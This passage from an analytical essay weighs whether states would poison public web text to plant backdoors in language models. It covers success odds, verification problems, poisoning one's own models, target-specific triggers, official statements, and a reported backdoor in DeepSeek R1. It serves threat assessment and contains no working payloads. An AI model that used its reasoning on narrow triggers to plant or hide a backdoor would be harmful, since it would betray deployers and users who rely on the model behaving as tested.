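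Banerjee and Aarne call web poisoning a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker does not control whether the text passes the filters or has the intended effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that enough text gets into the training set, a 20% chance that the backdoor survives later training, a 40% chance that the target uses the model and a 50% chance that the trigger appears in the target's work. The attack needs all four, so its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2%. An insider at the developer could raise the first figure to nearly 100%, but the overall chance would still be only about 4%.

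The attacker also has difficulty checking whether the poisoning worked. Entering the trigger into the public version of a model tests that version, but it leaves a record with the provider and doesn't show how a separate government version behaves. A state may therefore go to war without knowing whether its poisoning will work, whereas a thief knows what he has stolen and someone who floods a website can see it fail.

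### Poisoning your own models

An attacker's own country also trains models on the public web. Chinese companies use English text and American code, so faulty programs planted to weaken American models could also weaken Chinese ones. If a successful backdoor in the invented example also caused $1.5 billion of damage at home, the payoff would fall from $14 million to a loss of $16 million.

A state could give its own developers a list of poisoned pages to leave out of their training data. This would protect them from the original pages, but not from copies that other people may have posted on other sites. The list would also expose the operation if it were leaked or stolen. A state spreading propaganda has little need for such a list, because a government is usually happy for its own country's models to repeat its views.

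The best reply to this objection is that a backdoor does no harm where its trigger never appears. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that operatives could use a trigger found only at the target, or require two conditions at once, so that the model behaves normally everywhere else. The file path in the agent experiment, which contained a particular company's name, is close to such a trigger. With a trigger this specific, Chinese developers might train on the same poisoned text and suffer no damage.

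The reply is convincing for very specific triggers but less so for broad ones. Chinese programmers use a lot of software written in the US, so a backdoor that responds to American coding habits would affect them too. A narrow trigger reaches fewer targets, which reduces the gain, and somebody has to make sure the trigger appears at those targets. If that requires a spy inside the target, the spy might be able to steal files or plant malicious software directly.

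Even if the trigger is perfect, anyone who discovers it can also use the backdoor, including the victim. If Chinese models had learned the same behaviour, American intelligence officers who found the trigger could turn it against China.

### What governments have said

Official statements show that governments worry about poisoned AI data, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone has poisoned it. According to the trade site ExecutiveGov, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners issued guidance in 2025 on protecting AI data, including by checking where it came from. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for AI systems in national security that can resist such attacks. Both documents are about preparing for poisoning, which is sensible whether or not it has already happened.

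ExecutiveGov also writes that adversaries are "actively seeking ways" to compromise military AI and may be targeting its training data. Its examples are laboratory experiments, prompt injection and the Pravda network, and it names no attack on military training data. The article promotes a defence conference with a session on the subject, so its claims warrant some caution. But it identifies a plausible route, because the Pentagon gives its staff access to commercial language models, which are trained partly on public text.

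The US intelligence agencies published their yearly threat assessment on 18 March 2026 (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* reports that the agencies consider China the most capable competitor in AI and say that it aims to displace the US as leader by 2030. That ambition gives China a reason to steal models and perhaps to sabotage them, but it doesn't show which China would choose.

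US agencies have publicly named the Chinese companies they accuse of model theft by distillation, but no government appears to have publicly accused another of planting a backdoor in a language model through its training data.

Banerjee and Aarne say such attacks are already happening, but their example involves no state. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek's R1 by placing text in public code repositories. Their source is an article Pliny co-wrote. DeepSeek has not published R1's training data, so outsiders cannot easily confirm that the model learned the behaviour from those files.

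A government agency that found a foreign backdoor in a military model might keep quiet so that it could study the attacker, or even feed them false information. Secrecy would hide both successful attacks and successful defences, so the lack of public accusations is only modest evidence that states have not tried such attacks.
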